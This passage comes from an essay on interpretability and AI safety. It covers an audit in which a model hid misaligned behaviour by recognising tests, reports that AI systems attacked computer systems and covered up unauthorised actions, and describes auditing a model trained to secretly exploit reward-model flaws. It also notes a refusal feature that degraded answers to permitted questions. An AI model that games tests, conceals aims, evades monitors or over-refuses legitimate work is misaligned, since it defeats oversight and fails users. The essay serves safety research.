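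Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behavior rose to about 8 per cent. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

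The audit shows that a test score can be badly misleading, and that a partial understanding of the model was enough to reveal this. The 8 per cent figure is less certain. The method only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. But changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the bad behavior might be a side effect. Nanda, Engels and colleagues themselves call ruling out side effects a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same strength and see whether misbehavior rises as much.

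The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for judging methods by tasks. For much of 2024 it measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations and how few features they needed. The scores improved, but nobody could say what an improvement meant for understanding a model. The team learned more by trying a task. It had expected a classifier built on interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

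The team points out that a task can also mislead researchers, since a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. The team wants researchers to judge ambitious work by the same kind of practical result, but doesn't claim that such work should stop. That standard may be too strict for basic science, which often has no application for decades, but the team wants results within about ten years because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive sooner.

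A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their text a weaker basis for monitoring. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act.

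Both changes of strategy are better evidence about what is useful now than about which level would eventually give the best explanation, and neither proves that a full account is impossible. The teams have deadlines, and an approach that might succeed in twenty years is a poor choice for someone who has to investigate an incident this month.

### Whether valuable abilities can be explained

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and argues that a full account is impossible in principle. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

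1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behavior on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied if–then rules collected from human experts.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, and whatever they leave out is what makes language models valuable.

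The phrase "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers every possible set of readable rules. In step 4 the historical evidence concerns the rules that engineers managed to write after interviewing experts. Those systems failed partly because experts couldn't state much of what they knew. Researchers who study a trained network don't need anyone to state this knowledge, because they can experiment on the network directly.

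Cheng's argument also mismatches levels, since it concludes that no vocabulary will work because one, if–then rules, fails. The clock procedure for modular addition is a small-scale counterexample. It describes the network with cosines, which people understand well, and accounts for nearly all of the network's scores. Cheng might reply that language models have many variables that continuously affect one another, which separate rules can't capture. But the planets also continuously affect one another, and a short set of equations describes how.

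The program that runs a language model is a complete list of rules, and it is exactly as capable as the model. If these rules count as an explanation, step 4 is false. If they don't count because nobody could read them all, the argument shows at most that the whole model has no explanation short enough to be useful. Individual valuable abilities might still have one, just as a person can read any one book in a library that is too large to read in full.

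Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value. Cheng also recommends limiting what an AI system can reach or do, as a country guards nuclear weapons with locks and several keyholders instead of relying on the guards' good character. This advice doesn't depend on the paper's proof, since such limits are sensible whether or not the system can be explained. However, someone still has to know enough about the system's abilities to choose limits that will hold.

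### When a network makes up for a missing part

A better argument against relying on mechanisms starts from multiple realizability within a single network. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed layers from Chinchilla 7B, a language model, while it recalled facts. For each layer they compared its direct contribution to the answer with the drop that followed when they removed it and let the later layers respond. Call the first quantity D and the second T. If nothing compensates for the loss, T equals D. The share that later layers make up is

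(D − T) / D

If a layer contributes 10 points to the right answer's score and removing it lowers the score by only 3, the later layers have made up 70 per cent of the loss, which was roughly the typical figure. This model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off and so encourages backups.

Self-repair can mislead researchers who use the field's most common test, which is to remove a part and see what changes. If little changes, they may conclude that the part does nothing, even though it normally performs most of the task. Removing the parts behind a dangerous ability may also leave the ability largely intact. More generally, a network's internal patterns can change while its behavior stays the same, so a monitor that recognizes one pattern may miss another with the same effect. The problem has persisted since 2023. Google DeepMind's team cited self-repair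 as one reason it thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far off, and Yavuz later found that two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each produce the same effect.

An account of the undamaged network can be correct despite self-repair. A layer can be the normal source of the fact even if other layers would compensate for its removal, just as a hospital with a generator normally runs on mains electricity. But the account is incomplete for anyone who plans to intervene, since someone who wants to cut the hospital's power also needs to know about the generator.

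Defenders of higher-level descriptions also reply that a coarser description may stay true while the details change. The different circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for copying a word worked on one another's inputs, so "the model copies what followed last time" was true of all of them. Descriptions of a goal or a character trait may be stable in the same way. But a description can also be stable because it is vague. "The model is trying to give an answer that people will approve of" could remain true while a model changes from honest to manipulative. For safety, a description has to be coarse enough to survive changes in the details and fine enough to separate acceptable from dangerous behavior. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether such a description exists for a particular danger.

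### Predicting familiar behavior

If the right description depends on the purpose, the dispute can't be settled for safety work as a whole. Zednik offers a way to divide it up. Besides the teller, the loan officer, the regulator and the engineer, Zednik considers the applicant and the earlier customers whose records trained the system. Zednik connects these people's needs to Marr's levels through questions about what a system does and why, how it does it, and where in the system it happens. These questions are sorted by people's roles, but one examiner may have several jobs, and each job may need a different answer.

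The easiest job is to predict how a model will act in situations much like those where people have already observed it. A record of its behavior is usually enough, perhaps summarized as goals and habits. A company that has used a model to answer a million customer questions can estimate its error rate on the next thousand without examining its internals. Knowing the training task can help predict where errors will cluster, as it did with GPT-4's counting.

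Tools that read a model's activations aren't necessarily more reliable than methods that use its behavior. In *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report a small pilot that tried to predict how editing a prompt would affect the model Gemma-2-2B-IT. On unfamiliar kinds of question, a probe of the activations did no better than chance. Its Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts, was 0.501, against 0.104 for a method that used the model's behavior. On the usual version of the scale, always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25, so either the pilot used another version or the probe was often confidently wrong. The pilot tested only one probe on one small model, so it is weak evidence about other tools.

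The danger is that people misjudge what is familiar. Sonnet 4.5's developers thought a test resembled the model's ordinary work, but the model could distinguish the two. A new version, a new tool or a longer task can also make a model's past record irrelevant without anyone noticing.

### Repairing a fault

Someone who has to correct a model needs to know what causes the fault, which a record of behavior often can't show. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

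With two options, that is close to guessing. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers every time would have scored near zero. The researchers traced the effect to features that detect harm, which interacted with a refusal feature to keep the model from attending to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. The explanation is algorithmic, since it identifies the step that went wrong. To change that step, however, the researchers had to locate it in particular features, though they did not need to explain the rest of the network.

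The result is preliminary, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The feature presumably helps the model refuse requests it ought to refuse, so a developer who suppressed it everywhere to improve quiz scores might make the model less safe, and the scores would not reveal the damage. The developer therefore needs to test both whether the repair fixed the fault and what else it changed.

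Sometimes the best repair is outside the network, in the training data. A developer could correct the badly translated examples behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian without knowing which weights those examples had altered. This also avoids the problem of self-repair, because the next model never learns the behavior, although the developer has to train again and check that no other examples cause it.

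### Finding concealed aims

An auditor who suspects a hidden aim has to work out the model's goals, but can't rely on its behavior or what it says about itself. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could do this. They trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training, even by exploiting their flaws. One supposed flaw was that recipes scored higher if they included chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

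| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The weights and the training data | All found the hidden objective |
| One team | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, analyzing activations with sparse autoencoders, and using prompts designed to expose the model's flaws. The experiment is strong evidence that outside auditors need to do more than chat with a model. It is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside the network, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. A team with only the data might have done just as well.

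Later work has begun to separate the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. Anthropic used the same tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found signs that the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so.

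The evidence suggests that auditors need to combine levels. A hypothesis about goals tells them what to look for, and activations or training data provide evidence that is hard for the model to control through what it writes. But an active deception feature could mean that the model is deceiving someone or that it is reading a spy novel, so auditors also have to show that changing the suspected state changes the behavior, and that the behavior fits the proposed aim in new situations. Marks and colleagues' model passed a test of this kind, since it also exploited flaws that it had read about but never been trained to exploit.

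The main weakness of these audits is that the researchers planted the aims, so each model had something to find and they knew what it was. An aim that arose by accident might have no documents behind it and be spread across several traits, as misalignment sometimes seems to be. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model is harmless or the auditors missed something. Researchers can at least use planted aims to measure how often a method misses aims of that kind. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

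### Assurance about untested situations

The hardest job is predicting how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Researchers could test every input to a model that does modular addition, but not to one that writes software or runs a laboratory. Anyone giving assurances about such a model needs a description that has held in a wide range of cases, and a reason to think that whatever makes the description true will still be present in new ones.

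A procedure can provide such a reason if researchers know which inputs the model handles with it, and a character trait might if it has survived attempts to break it. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete for current language models, because researchers have traced only parts of their procedures and traits can depend on triggers no one has tested. No single level of description is currently known to be enough for broad assurance about a powerful model.

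People still have to decide whether to use these systems, and they often rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a good document no longer proves that anyone understands the system. Teams write safety cases under time pressure, and AI can now produce a coherent argument that nobody has thought through.

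They propose that decision-makers show their understanding of four things: the argument for safety, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. A document called the Understanding Basis has to show that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence and agrees with outside knowledge, or explain why it doesn't. It also has to list what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, which are simplifications that are strictly false but true enough for the purpose, such as treating gas molecules as points.

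Every higher-level description of a neural network contains simplifications of this kind, so the requirement is particularly useful here. Suppose a safety case assumes that an agent's written reasoning will reveal any plan to sabotage its work. That is false in general, but it may be true enough for a model that can't carry out a long plan without writing it down. This may change when the company installs a more capable model. If the safety case states the assumption, someone can check it at each upgrade.

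The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that they understand enough to make this decision. For each of the four subjects, they must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They must also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. This is a much better test than asking people to rate their own understanding, because Bonezzi and colleagues found that such ratings fall as soon as people try to explain. An executive might describe a monitoring system fluently but be unable to predict what would happen if it went offline for an hour.

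Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They examined the risk that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The exercise led them to change both the system and the safety argument. For example, they had to consider how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, and what to do about code already in robots it had sold. They also found that companies like RobotCorp need safety cases for the underlying model, which AI developers don't currently make available to them.

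An important part of the method is untested, because the researchers worked through the case by playing roles and have not yet given anyone the tests they designed of a decision-maker's understanding. The method could also become another form to fill in, with AI writing the statements. It can't supply knowledge that doesn't exist. If no researcher knows how an agent will behave when it has a chance to escape oversight, a decision-maker can only record that the answer is unknown.

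Recording it is useful if the company is then willing to change its plans. Barrett and colleagues found that changing one part of a decision can sometimes resolve trouble in understanding another. If RobotCorp cannot show that the agent will never insert harmful code, it could keep the agent away from the software that controls a robot's speed and force near people, and give each robot a separate mechanical limit on both. Engineers would then have to understand the limit and how it could fail, which is far easier than predicting everything the agent might write.
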